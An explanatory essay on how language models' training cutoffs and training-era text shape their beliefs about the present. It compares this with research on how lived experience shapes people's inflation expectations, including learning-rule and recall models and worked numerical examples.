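# How a language model's training era shapes its beliefs about the present world

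## Training cutoffs and the ways a model can be wrong about the present

A large language model learns from a collection of text that ends at a certain date, and people go on using the model for months or years afterward. The model lacks facts from after that date. It is an open question whether it also leans towards the conditions of the years it learned from when it forecasts or judges the present. A model trained mostly on text from a decade of low interest rates might keep expecting low rates after reading that they have risen, or it might reason from the new figure.

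### Why a model in use is always behind

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in the collection from the text before it. It learns facts and typical figures along with grammar, because a model that has learned last year's mortgage rates will better predict the next word of an article about mortgages. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further with instructions, worked examples and feedback. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large datasets for language ability, then gave it "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant.

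The knowledge cutoff is the date at which, according to the developer, the training text ends. Training and testing then take months, and use begins only at release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page, lists a cutoff in January 2026, release on June 9, 2026, and retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. By that earliest retirement date, more than sixteen months will have passed since the model's training text ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the launch on September 3, so that model was already four months behind on its first day.

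In early December 2026, the newest models have training cutoffs about half a year old. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, from Fable 5.2 to the small Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists May 18, 2026 for its most capable model and June 1 for its everyday one. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists two cutoffs, March 2026 for some domains and January 2025 for others. In the domains with the January 2025 cutoff, the model is nearly two years out of date.

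Anthropic also publishes two dates per model but defines them differently. The training data cutoff is when the training text ends. The reliable knowledge cutoff, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines it, is "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". Both fall in June 2026 for Fable 5.1. For the older Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the training data cutoff. Such gaps probably arise because people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training data has less text about the last months before its cutoff.

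### Why the effective cutoff is often earlier

A model's stated cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data, and most of that data is older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model actually knows a given subject. In the paper's example, a layperson asks a model with an advertised cutoff in 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code.

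They measured it with Wikipedia, because Wikipedia keeps its old versions. For some 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles they collected the text as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then computed each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity measures how improbable a model rates a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and p is the probability the model assigned to each token based on the ones before it. A model trained on the 2019 article on Liverpool will assign a higher probability to the 2019 wording than to the 2023 wording, so its perplexity is lowest on the version closest to its training text. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexity over all the articles for each month, dropping the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average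 as the effective cutoff.

The method gave the right date where the date was already known. Three families of models were trained only on the Pile, a curated collection that contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia repeated three times, and their perplexity dipped sharply at March 2020. The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, even though their training text includes a 2023 copy. Cheng and colleagues searched that text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

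"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" gives two reasons why a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one. First, most developers take much of their text from the web archive Common Crawl, and a crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online that year, including copies of Wikipedia pages from as far back as 2016. Second, the software developers use to remove repeated text misses copies that differ only in spacing or in a citation number, so old versions accumulate while the current official copy usually appears once. The developers of one Falcon model excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still aligned with Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites had copies. Removing duplicates can also move the effective cutoff back, as it did when a deduplicated version of the Pile kept only one of the three copies of the 2020 Wikipedia that had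 been included deliberately.

All of this evidence comes from open models of 2024 and earlier. It has to come from open models because nobody outside a company can search a closed model's training text. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that makes the open model Olmo, quotes one of the researchers as saying that they ran the same tests on some closed models but could not verify the findings. The mechanism is well established, but the size of its effect in the models of late 2026 is unknown.

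Closed models can still be tested more crudely, by asking them about the news. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) selected 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. The questions asked for details that nobody could have given before they were reported. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and an algorithm that detects breaks in a series then located the dates at which the tested model's average score dropped.

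| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Drops measured by Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
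| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is an example of a model with a partial cutoff. Its average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers first pretrained such models on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller supply of newer text. However, at least eleven models from nine developers have their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and nine companies are very unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same week. A shared factor, perhaps the web data they all use, seems a better explanation. Harder questions cannot fully explain the drops, because Grok 4's scores stayed even through that month. Whatever the cause, many models are less reliable about the last year or two before their stated cutoff than about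 earlier years.

### What the gap costs

Temporal misalignment is a mismatch between the period a model learned from and the period in which people use or test it. The standard demonstration is *Mind the Gap*, in which Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included articles from the test years, though not the test articles themselves. On the largest news collection, the older model's perplexity was 21.33, 16% worse than the other model's 18.38. The gap was 6% on a second news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts. On all three collections, it widened as the test month got further from the end of the older model's training text.

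The older model's predictions worsened most for names and numbers, and more for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Making a model larger did not solve the problem, and a small model trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger without it. On words that had barely existed before 2018, the older model's perplexity fell from 695 at a word's first appearance in an article to 76 at its second, as long as the first was still within the text the model could read. The model could copy the word from that earlier text, and giving a model recent documents along with a question relies on the same ability.

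Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, have since shown how regular the effect is. They pretrained a separate small model on each year of web text and tested every model on every year. Writing L(s,t) for the loss (the prediction error) of a model from year s on text from year t, they computed the excess loss

ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t),

which is the penalty for coming from the wrong year. It grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was also larger when a model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text, and every model in use is in the harder position.

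Later tests covered events rather than wording. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built FreshBench from forecasting questions and found that accuracy fell on questions from after a model's release. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 66% correctly on earlier questions and between 36% and 47% on later ones. Many models also did better on older pre-release questions than on more recent ones. Zhu and colleagues call this nostalgia bias and describe it as a model seeming "stuck in the past". The result doesn't fully support that description, because accuracy on old questions measures how much a model retains about each year. A model could know 2015 better than 2022 and still judge 2026 soundly once it had the facts.

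### Three errors in one question about interest rates

Suppose a central bank kept its main interest rate near zero for most of the years in a model's training text, then raised it to 4% after the cutoff. A user asks what the rate will be in a year, and the model answers that it will stay close to zero. At least three faults could produce that answer.

**A fact can be missing** because no text the model learned from records the rise. Giving the model the current rate in one sentence fixes this, but often nothing in the answer shows that the fix is needed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It answered from older, laxer US standards and expressed no doubt, although the level now matched a European limit set in February 2024. Models also don't reliably decline to answer when they lack the information. For example,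 gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff.

**A wrong idea of today's date.** Suppose the training text also contains the bank's projections of near zero at the end of 2025 and 2% at the end of 2026. In December 2025, a user asks about "a year from now". A model that takes the present to be December 2024 will use the projection for 2025 and answer near zero instead of 2%. No training document records when people will use the model. Models also misjudge their own cutoffs, giving dates up to nearly three years too early in the table above. Researchers can also estimate where a model places itself in time from the year at which its verbs switch from past to future tense. Stating the date should correct the error, but Google's Gemini 3 has disputed the year even when a user insisted on it.

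**An expectation shaped by the training years.** Now the user gives the model today's date, the 4% rate and a month of financial news in which the bank signals no cuts. The model still forecasts 1%, or calls 4% abnormally high and bound to fall. It already has every relevant fact the user could supply. The years of near-zero rates seem to have set its idea of what is normal, and the news has shifted that idea too little. This is called anchoring to the training window, the span of years from which most of the training text comes.

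A low interest rate forecast does not by itself establish anchoring. Rates sometimes fall back after a rise, and a long record of low rates is legitimate evidence about where they may go. Anchoring means giving that record too much weight relative to newer evidence, and it is hard to say how much weight is right.

Anchoring is seriously disputed, unlike the missing facts and the confusion about dates. The finding that training text is older than its label makes anchoring more plausible, because the typical year of a model's text is then earlier than the stated cutoff suggests. But this finding about training data doesn't show how models use a new figure when they have one, which is the point in dispute.

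## How lived experience shapes people's economic expectations

The suspicion that a forecaster can know the current figure and still lean towards older ones comes from research on people. Economists call it an experience effect when people give more weight to events they lived through than to events they only know about. Americans, for example, have long used the name "Depression babies" for those who lived through the 1930s and supposedly avoided the stock market ever after. Standard economic theory instead assumes that everyone draws on the same historical record, so a crash counts the same whether a person lived through it or read about it.

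### Stock returns over a lifetime

Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies* (2011), turned the folklore into something testable. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of what US households own, with data from 1960 to 2007. For each household they took the return on US stocks, after inflation, in every year since the head of the household was born. They then combined those returns into one weighted average:

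A = Σ w(k) · R(t−k), with w(k) = (age − k)^λ / Σ (age − k)^λ

Here R(t−k) is the return k years before the survey, and both sums run from k = 1 to age − 1. The parameter λ sets how quickly the weights decline for earlier years. At λ = 0, every year since birth counts equally. At λ = 1, the weights fall in a straight line from last year back to birth, and a negative λ would make childhood count most. Malmendier and Nagel estimated the λ that best explained what households did and got values from 1.1 to 1.9, depending on the specification. Recent years therefore mattered most, but returns from decades earlier still had some influence on older households.

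Households that had lived through better stock returns said they were more willing to take financial risks. They were also more likely to own stocks, and those that owned stocks put more of their money into them. Experience with bonds predicted who owned bonds but had no positive effect on stock ownership. This is evidence against the explanation that good returns lead people to take more risks just by making them richer, because money made on bonds can also buy stocks.

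In the crash of 2008, US stocks lost about 36% after inflation, 44 percentage points below their average annual return of 8.2% since 1871. With λ = 1, just below the estimated range, the latest year has a weight of 29/(1 + 2 + … + 29) = 29/435, or 6.7%, for a 30-year-old and 59/1770, or 3.3%, for a 60-year-old. The crash therefore lowers the younger person's experienced return by about 3 points and the older person's by about 1.5. Only about 20% of 30-year-olds owned stocks in 2007, and Malmendier and Nagel calculate that this lower experienced return would cut that share by about 6 points. The cut for 60-year-olds would be about half as large. By 2039, when the 30-year-old of 2009 turns 60, the weight on 2008 will have fallen to 1.6%.

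A person who sells stocks after a crash may expect poor returns, or may expect normal returns but be less willing to take risks. *Depression Babies* reports that households with bad experiences were also more pessimistic about future stock returns, which suggests that beliefs are at least part of the explanation. But what people own always reflects both their expectations and their willingness to take risks. Inflation forecasts are a cleaner test of beliefs because people state their expectations directly in surveys.

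### A learning rule that slows with age

Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, used 57 years of answers to the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which asks Americans how much they expect prices to rise over the next year. They treated each person as a statistician whose records begin at birth. After every quarter, the person compares actual inflation with their own estimate and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the surprise. That fraction is the gain. In the simplest version of the rule, which Malmendier and Nagel set out in an early draft, people estimate only the average rate of inflation, m:

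m(new) = m(old) + γ · (π − m(old)), with γ = θ / age

Here π is the latest inflation rate, γ is the gain and age is in quarters. With θ = 1, the rule produces a plain average of every quarter since birth. A larger θ gives more weight to recent quarters. For any θ, the gain falls with age, because one more quarter changes a long record less than a short one. In the full version, people also estimate how persistent inflation is. Someone whose experience of inflation comes mostly from the 1970s will then believe that inflation is high on average and that a rise tends to last.

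Malmendier and Nagel did not assume that people ignore everything outside their own lives. A person's stated expectation combines two forecasts:

expectation = β · (forecast from lifetime experience) + (1 − β) · (forecast common to all ages)

The common forecast can include news reports, professional opinion and the whole historical record. A separate term for each survey date absorbs it, so β reflects only the differences between age groups that their inflation histories explain. If everyone learned from the same history in the same way, β would be zero. In the 2012 version of the paper, Malmendier and Nagel estimate β at 0.672 and θ at 3.044. Two people whose experienced inflation differs by one percentage point therefore differ by about two-thirds of a point in the inflation they expect next year.

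θ in the inflation rule is roughly equal to λ + 1 in the stock-market formula, so the range of 1.1 to 1.9 for λ corresponds to 2.1 to 2.9 for θ. Estimates from a survey of forecasts and a survey of investments therefore imply that the influence of past experience fades at similar rates.

Generations disagreed most about future inflation in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when people under 40 expected a rate almost 3 percentage points higher than people over 60 did. The older group had also lived through the stable inflation of the 1950s and 1960s. The gap faded slowly, over years of moderate inflation.

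### One inflation history at 30 and at 70

Suppose inflation has always been 2%, except for ten years at 7% that ended forty years ago. A 70-year-old lived through those ten years between the ages of 20 and 30, while a 30-year-old was born after they ended.

Round θ to 3 and use the simple rule for average inflation. If a person of age A applies it every quarter, everything that happened up to age a ends up with a combined weight of about (a/A)³. For the 70-year-old, the decade of high inflation has a weight of

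(30/70)³ − (20/70)³ = 0.0787 − 0.0233 = 0.0554.

The 70-year-old's estimate of average inflation is therefore 2 + 0.0554 × 5, or 2.28%. The 30-year-old's is 2%.

Now inflation returns to 7% for a year. That year has a weight of 1 − (30/31)³, or 9.4%, in the younger person's record and 1 − (70/71)³, or 4.2%, in the older person's. The younger person's estimate rises by 0.47 points and the older person's by 0.20, so both are now about 2.5%.

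The rule predicts that if inflation suddenly returns, older people will start out expecting more of it, while younger people will revise their expectations faster and catch up. This simple rule understates how much people's forecasts move, because it leaves out their beliefs about persistence. It still shows that when θ is around 3, a distant decade out of seventy years carries only a twentieth of the total weight.

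### Experience on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee

Lifetime experience of inflation helps predict the views even of members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Unlike survey respondents, who may rely on memory because they don't know the inflation figures, committee members know the data. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) used the learning rule to calculate an inflation forecast for every member since 1951, based on the inflation of that member's lifetime. These forecasts helped predict how members voted and how hawkish their speeches sounded, where a hawk is someone who puts low inflation ahead of other aims such as employment. They also helped explain why members' twice-yearly inflation projections differed.

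The committee's decisions show the same influence. According to the 2017 version of *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, the average lifetime experience of the members at a meeting helped explain the interest rate they chose, even after accounting for the Taylor rule, a standard formula that links the rate to inflation and the state of the economy. Members at a meeting have the same data and staff analysis, so if their birth years still help predict their views, missing information is unlikely to be the whole reason.

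### The inflation surge of 2021

US inflation was low and stable for nearly four decades before the pandemic, a period economists call the Great Moderation. In 2021 it averaged 6.93%, measured as the annualized monthly rise in consumer prices. Professional forecasters surveyed that year expected 3.89% on average, and the Congressional Budget Office expected 2.65%. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that the forecasters underestimated inflation because their evidence came overwhelmingly from years when it was low and stable, and makes the same argument about households and statistical models.

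The household evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey. In February 2021, before any large surprise in the price figures, the median respondent over 60 expected 4.0% inflation over the next year, and the median respondent under 40 expected 3.0%. By mid-year the older group was near 6%, while the younger group stayed below 5% throughout 2021. The gap peaked at nearly 2 percentage points, compared with around half a point before 2020. It had essentially vanished by 2024, by which time the younger group had also lived through an inflation surge.

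For the statistical evidence, Stevanović started with a simple model that forecasts each month's inflation from a constant, the previous month's inflation and the model's latest error. Estimated on data from 1960 to 2020, it forecast 3.52% for 2021. Those data do include the 1970s, but quiet months far outnumber them. If a sample of T months has T_N normal months and T_C crisis months, each type with its own constant α, the estimated constant comes out at approximately

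α ≈ (T_N/T) · α_N + (T_C/T) · α_C

and this is close to the normal-times value α_N whenever crises are rare. Stevanović then gave the 1970s more say. One way was to take the errors that a model of this kind made when forecasting the year from February 1978 and add them to the 2021 forecast. Another was to re-estimate the model on 1973 to 1980 alone.

| Method, using data up to December 2020 | Average forecast for 2021 |
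|---|---|
| Simple model, estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52% |
| Model that can switch between low and high inflation | 3.29% |
| Average of five machine-learning models using about 128 economic series | 3.00% |
| Simple model plus its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Simple model plus its average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00% |
| Simple model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19% |
| Actual inflation | 6.93% |

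More sophisticated methods did no better than the simple model when they learned from the same years. The near-perfect 6.83% was somewhat lucky. The monthly forecasts missed badly in both directions (4.65% for October, when the actual figure was 11.51%), and averaging the errors over the whole period from 1973 to 1980 lowers the forecast to 5.00%. The method also depends on someone choosing the right decade. Stevanović points out that by December 2020 supply-chain pressure was at a record, oil prices were recovering and monetary policy was loose. He had also used the 1970s as a guide in May 2021, when his forecasts were far above any others. The choice of decade was therefore not pure hindsight, but one success can't show how often the method would raise false alarms in quieter years.

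Stevanović re-estimated the ordinary methods every month with new figures, but this did not fix their forecasts either. By September 2021, after five consecutive months with inflation above 5%, the simple model's forecasts for the rest of the year were still not much above 5%. From May onwards, the machine-learning models raised their forecasts for the next few months, but they kept projecting a rapid return to pre-pandemic rates. These models included the current figures, but the older data still outweighed them.

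### Age, period and cohort

People over 60 differ from people under 40 in many ways besides remembering the 1970s. Separating those differences runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that expectations depend on a person's age, on the year of the survey (the period) and on the year of birth (the cohort):

expectation = a · age + p · year + c · birth year

Age is the survey year minus the birth year. In a linear model with slopes a for age, p for survey year and c for birth year, adding any number to a and c and subtracting it from p therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. More survey data cannot distinguish between these sets of slopes, so a finding that older people expect more inflation could reflect ageing or the generation they belong to.

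Malmendier and Nagel reply that lifetime experience differs from birth year. Experience changes every year within each cohort, and it predicts which way the generations will disagree. Ageing alone can't explain why the young expected more inflation in 1980 and the old expected more in 2021. The gap between the generations also closed after 1980 and again by 2024, which should not happen if it came from a permanent trait of one generation. Such a trait could explain the reversal, since many of the under-40s of 1980 were among the over-60s of 2021. In the stock-market study, Malmendier and Nagel could control for age and survey year together and add separate terms for almost every cohort.

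This is a good reply, but it assumes that the learning rule has roughly the right shape. In a student thesis, *Persistence of Memory?*, Yu (2015) re-estimated the inflation model on survey data from 1966 to 2013 and got almost identical numbers, but cautioned that the model does not separate cohort effects from each cohort's inflation experiences. The 2021 comparison is weaker still because, as Stevanović acknowledges, it does not control for other differences between the age groups. This was one reason for a further experiment that gave language models the career histories of older and younger economists.

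### Experience or information

Older people may just know more about the 1970s, rather than feel them more strongly. They may also follow different news or buy different things. Malmendier and Nagel include a term for each survey date, which removes the effect of information that all ages share. When they replaced it with professionals' forecasts, β barely changed, at 0.664. Controlling separately for a price index based on what elderly people buy and for gasoline prices made no significant difference.

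None of this accounts for information that only one generation has. A 70-year-old who knows that prices once rose by more than 10% a year has a relevant fact that many 30-year-olds lack, and using it is good forecasting. The committee study best addresses this problem, because members of any age could consult the record of past inflation, including the years before they were born.

Malmendier (2023) writes in *Experience Effects* that, in standard theory, living through a depression should affect investment no differently from reading about one. She explains why it does partly by the way personal experience alters the strength of connections in the brain. However, Stevanović cites a laboratory study by Salle and colleagues (2025) that makes the line between experiencing and learning about events less clear. Participants went through a simulation of past inflation, which durably shifted their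 beliefs. Because the researchers supplied the experience, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of age groups. But participants didn't lose their savings as people can in a real crisis. If a simulation is enough, part of the effect may come from seeing the figures one after another instead of in a summary, and not from having lived through hard times.

### Recall as an alternative to averaging

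In surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, the euro area and Japan, Gennaioli, Leva and colleagues (2024, *How Inflation Expectations De-Anchor*) found that the old revised their inflation expectations faster than the young in 2021. This directly contradicts the learning rule, in which the gain falls with age, so the young should have revised faster, by more than twice as much in the worked example. In the US, the prices older households paid had also risen less than those younger households paid. Stevanović treats the 2021 gap between age groups as support for the learning rule, but the rule explains only the higher starting point of the over-60s, not the widening that followed.

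Gennaioli and colleagues propose that people recall particular episodes rather than carry a running average, and that an episode comes to mind more easily the more it resembles the present. The chance of recalling a past inflation rate is proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from whatever prompts the memory. That distance grows with the square of the past rate's difference from current inflation and with the square of its difference from the person's average experience. It also depends on timing, since people recall both recent and early experiences more easily than those in between.

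This example weights memories only by their resemblance to current inflation, with the strength of that effect set at 0.05 purely for illustration. An older person has nine memories of 2% inflation for every memory of 8%. While inflation is 2%, each 8% memory gets a weight of e^(−0.05 × 36), or 0.165, against 1 for each 2% memory. The 8% memories then make up under 2% of what the person recalls, and the forecast is 2.1%. When inflation reaches 8%, the weights swap, so the 8% memories make up 40% of recall and the forecast rises to 4.4%. A younger person who has only known 2% inflation still forecasts 2%. But after a year at 8%, one memory in thirty is of high inflation, which raises that person's forecast to 3.0%. The young therefore start to catch up quickly, as they did in reality.

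Gennaioli and colleagues argue against the more conventional explanation that older people rationally keep a "high-inflation regime" in mind and switch to it when the signs appear. In their view, the young caught up too soon to have built such a regime from a few months of data. The New York survey asks each household for a single inflation forecast and, separately, for the probabilities of ten ranges, several of which describe falling prices. They also found that the single forecasts were systematically higher than the averages implied by the same households' probabilities, an inconsistency that no coherent set of beliefs should produce. On the recall account, this happens because people forget about falling prices until a question mentions them.

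Lived experience still matters in this account, but its influence depends on the present. Under the averaging rule, a long quiet period keeps people's expectations low, and new figures raise them only slowly. Under recall, a new figure can raise expectations quickly, provided it resembles something the person has lived through.

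## Two accounts of why a model's picture of the present is out of date

The two main explanations of how language models judge the present resemble the averaging and recall explanations of how people do. In the formative-years account, a model averages the conditions in its training window and leans towards that average even after reading that conditions have changed. In the conditional-prediction account, the model has learned how conditions vary, so it needs only today's date and recent news to judge the present.

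Researchers have shown parts of the mechanism behind each account, mostly with facts such as who holds an office, but no single paper makes the full case for either. Extending their results to inflation forecasts is an inference, and the inflation figures in the worked examples are invented.

### The training window as formative years

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the text on inflation comes from years at 2% and 30% from years at 6%, and that nothing in a passage reveals its year. If the model gives "2%" the probability q and "6%" the rest, its average penalty is

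loss = −0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so training pushes the model to reproduce the proportions in its text. Its expected inflation rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%. This is the model's default, its expected rate when the prompt contains no evidence. A model that always picks its most probable answer would output 2%. The 3.2% would appear only as the average of many randomly drawn answers.

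A period's weight in the default depends on how much text it left, not on how long it lasted. If inflation was 6% in two years out of ten and averaged 2% in the other eight, the calendar average would be 2.8%. For the average weighted by text to reach 3.2%, each high-inflation year would need to leave about 1.7 times as much text on inflation as a quiet year. That is plausible, because people write more about inflation when it is high. Stevanović notes that the *Wall Street Journal*'s attention to inflation was flat for the first four months of 2021 and rose sharply after the price figures released in May.

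Text often doesn't show when it was written. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that only 3.9% of sentences in a large collection of news articles named a year between 2010 and 2018. They argue that a model trained without dates on conflicting statements, such as that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and that he plays for the Lakers, ends up with low confidence in each, an effect they call averaging.

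To test it, they trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on news from 2010 to 2018 without dates. It often gave whichever answer was most prominent over the whole period, so some of its errors were out of date and others too recent. It named Michael Bloomberg as the head of New York City's government in 2016, though he had left office in 2013, and Theresa May as the head of the UK government in 2011, though she took office in 2016. It also did worse than models trained on single years when a fact had held for less than five years, and better when it had held for longer.

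Other work links a model's answers to the volume of text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) shows that a model is more likely to recall a fact that appeared often in its training text. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had GPT-3.5 estimate UK inflation without price data. Its estimates averaged 2.7% at the setting that best matched human answers, close to the average of 2.6% before its training cutoff.

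A model can also favour an older fact even when it has learned the newer one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder. They kept only the cases in which a model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of those cases, depending on the model, it still preferred the older name when the question had no date. They suggest that models favour older facts because those facts appeared more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly. The low rates show that this kind of conflict is uncommon, at least for office-holders.

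None of this yet explains why a model would resist a new figure placed in front of it. The best argument that it would is that a prompt changes nothing in the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, describes a model's forecast as

forecast = g(news)

where g is a fixed function that the model learned in training. Bybee gave GPT-3.5 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021, one at a time, and asked whether each would raise or lower various economic measures. The combined answers showed the same under-reaction to news as the forecasts of professional economists. Bybee argues that models should reflect the beliefs embedded in their training text.

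If so, a model could accept a 6% inflation figure and still expect it to fall back quickly, because most of the commentary it learned from treated high inflation as temporary. The training window would then affect how the model interprets news as well as what it expects when given no news. But Bybee also points out that the under-reaction might come from the articles themselves rather than the model's weights.

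### Prediction from the date and the news

The averaging argument assumes that nothing in a passage reveals its year, but most passages contain some clue. An article about strikes over pay and soaring fuel prices probably comes from a year of high inflation, and a model that uses this clue will predict the next figure better. If the clues always determined the figure, the loss in the example would fall from 0.61 to zero. A model that ignored them and gave 70/30 odds everywhere would have a higher loss, so training rewards learning how inflation varies with circumstances.

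The style and subject of undated text can also reveal when it was written. Thomas and colleagues measured how far the average content of web collections shifted from year to year. Within a single collection, the shift over time was as large as the distance between two collections, DCLM and Nemotron, in 2013.

The default of 3.2% then looks like the result of an underspecified question. Let y be the answer, x the question and t the date:

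P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, t) · P(t | x)

Without a date, the model averages over the dates the question might refer to. Stating the date t removes the need to average. Adding recent news n then gives P(y | x, t, n), the probability of answer y to question x given the date and the news, which is what a forecaster needs.

Dhingra and colleagues trained a dated model by putting a line such as "year: 2014" before each training text. The model named the right heads of government in New York and the UK, but its overall score on facts from 2010 to 2018 was 29.6 out of 100, slightly above the undated model's 28.1. It also learned something about how quickly facts change. As the stated year moved from 2019 towards 2029, its confidence in an answer from 2018 fell faster for facts that had changed before. However, none of the models predicted any of the changes that came after their training text, so a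 model that is given the date still needs newer information to learn what has happened since.

Ordinary models can use a stated year too. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four open models sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They then copied the model's internal representation of the player's name from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another year. The model shifted towards the club that matched the first year, while the scores of his other clubs barely changed. The stated year thus selects among several answers that the model has stored. The study covered only facts that a model already got right for at least two years, so it doesn't measure how often this selection succeeds.

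In the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues identified, putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases. This is partly a result of how they defined a conflict, because they counted a case only if a dated question favoured the newer name.

The theoretical basis for the use of news comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie and colleagues argue that a model in pretraining has to infer what kind of document it is reading in order to predict the rest, and that it later does the same with a prompt. They demonstrated this on a small artificial dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise treats a model's output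 as inference over concepts learned in pretraining and evoked by the prompt.

In the inflation example, the hidden concept is whether the present belongs to a low-inflation or a high-inflation period. Suppose the prompt contains a news report of a kind that is nine times as likely in a high-inflation period. By Bayes' rule,

P(high | report) = (0.3 × 9) / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.79

and the forecast rises from 3.2% to 0.21 × 2% + 0.79 × 6%, or about 5.2%. A second, independent report of the same kind raises the probability to 0.97 and the forecast to 5.9%. The 70/30 split is still part of the calculation, but two reports have almost cancelled its effect.

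An experiment by Stevanović suggests that even the default depends on the prompt. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o forecast US inflation for 2021 while playing either an economist who had worked since the early 1970s or one whose career began in the mid-2000s. With the data available in January 2021, the older economist's forecasts averaged 3.87% and the younger one's 2.42%. With the data available in October, they averaged 6.08% and 5.70%. Forecasts without an assigned career fell between the two at every date.

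The weights and the data were the same for both characters, so a short biography was enough to change how much the 1970s counted. But both models had already been trained on text about the 2021 surge. Stevanović's comparison assumes that this text affected both characters equally, and it cannot show how a model handles a present that its training data doesn't cover.

### The prior weight

One formula can express both accounts:

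judgment = w × default + (1 − w) × evidence in the prompt

Here w, the prior weight, is the share of the judgment that comes from the model's existing beliefs, and the evidence is the forecast that the prompt alone would justify. The formula summarizes a model's answers and doesn't describe how the model computes them. It has the same form as Malmendier and Nagel's formula for people's inflation expectations.

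A careful forecaster also gives the default some weight when evidence is thin. In the example, the evidence points to 6%, and the Bayesian forecast of 5.2% after one report corresponds to w = 0.29. The formative-years account predicts that w stays well above this level. The conditional-prediction account predicts that w falls to about the careful forecaster's level. The weights for the anchored model in this table are only illustrations:

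| Evidence in the prompt | Careful forecaster's w | Forecast | Anchored model's w | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.2% | 1 | 3.2% |
| One report | 0.29 | 5.2% | 0.7 | 4.0% |
| Two independent reports | 0.04 | 5.9% | 0.6 | 4.3% |

If w* is the weight that the evidence warrants, the error due to anchoring is

error = (w − w*) × (default − evidence)

After one report, the error is (0.7 − 0.29) × (3.2 − 6), or about −1.1 percentage points. If the present resembles the training window, the default and the evidence agree, so the error is close to zero for any w. Good forecasts in stable times are therefore not evidence against anchoring.

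Calculating w from a model's answer also requires knowing the model's default. Suppose the evidence points to 6% and the model answers 4%. With a default of 3.2%, w is (6 − 4) / (6 − 3.2), or 0.71. With a default of 2%, the most probable single answer in the toy case, w is 0.5.

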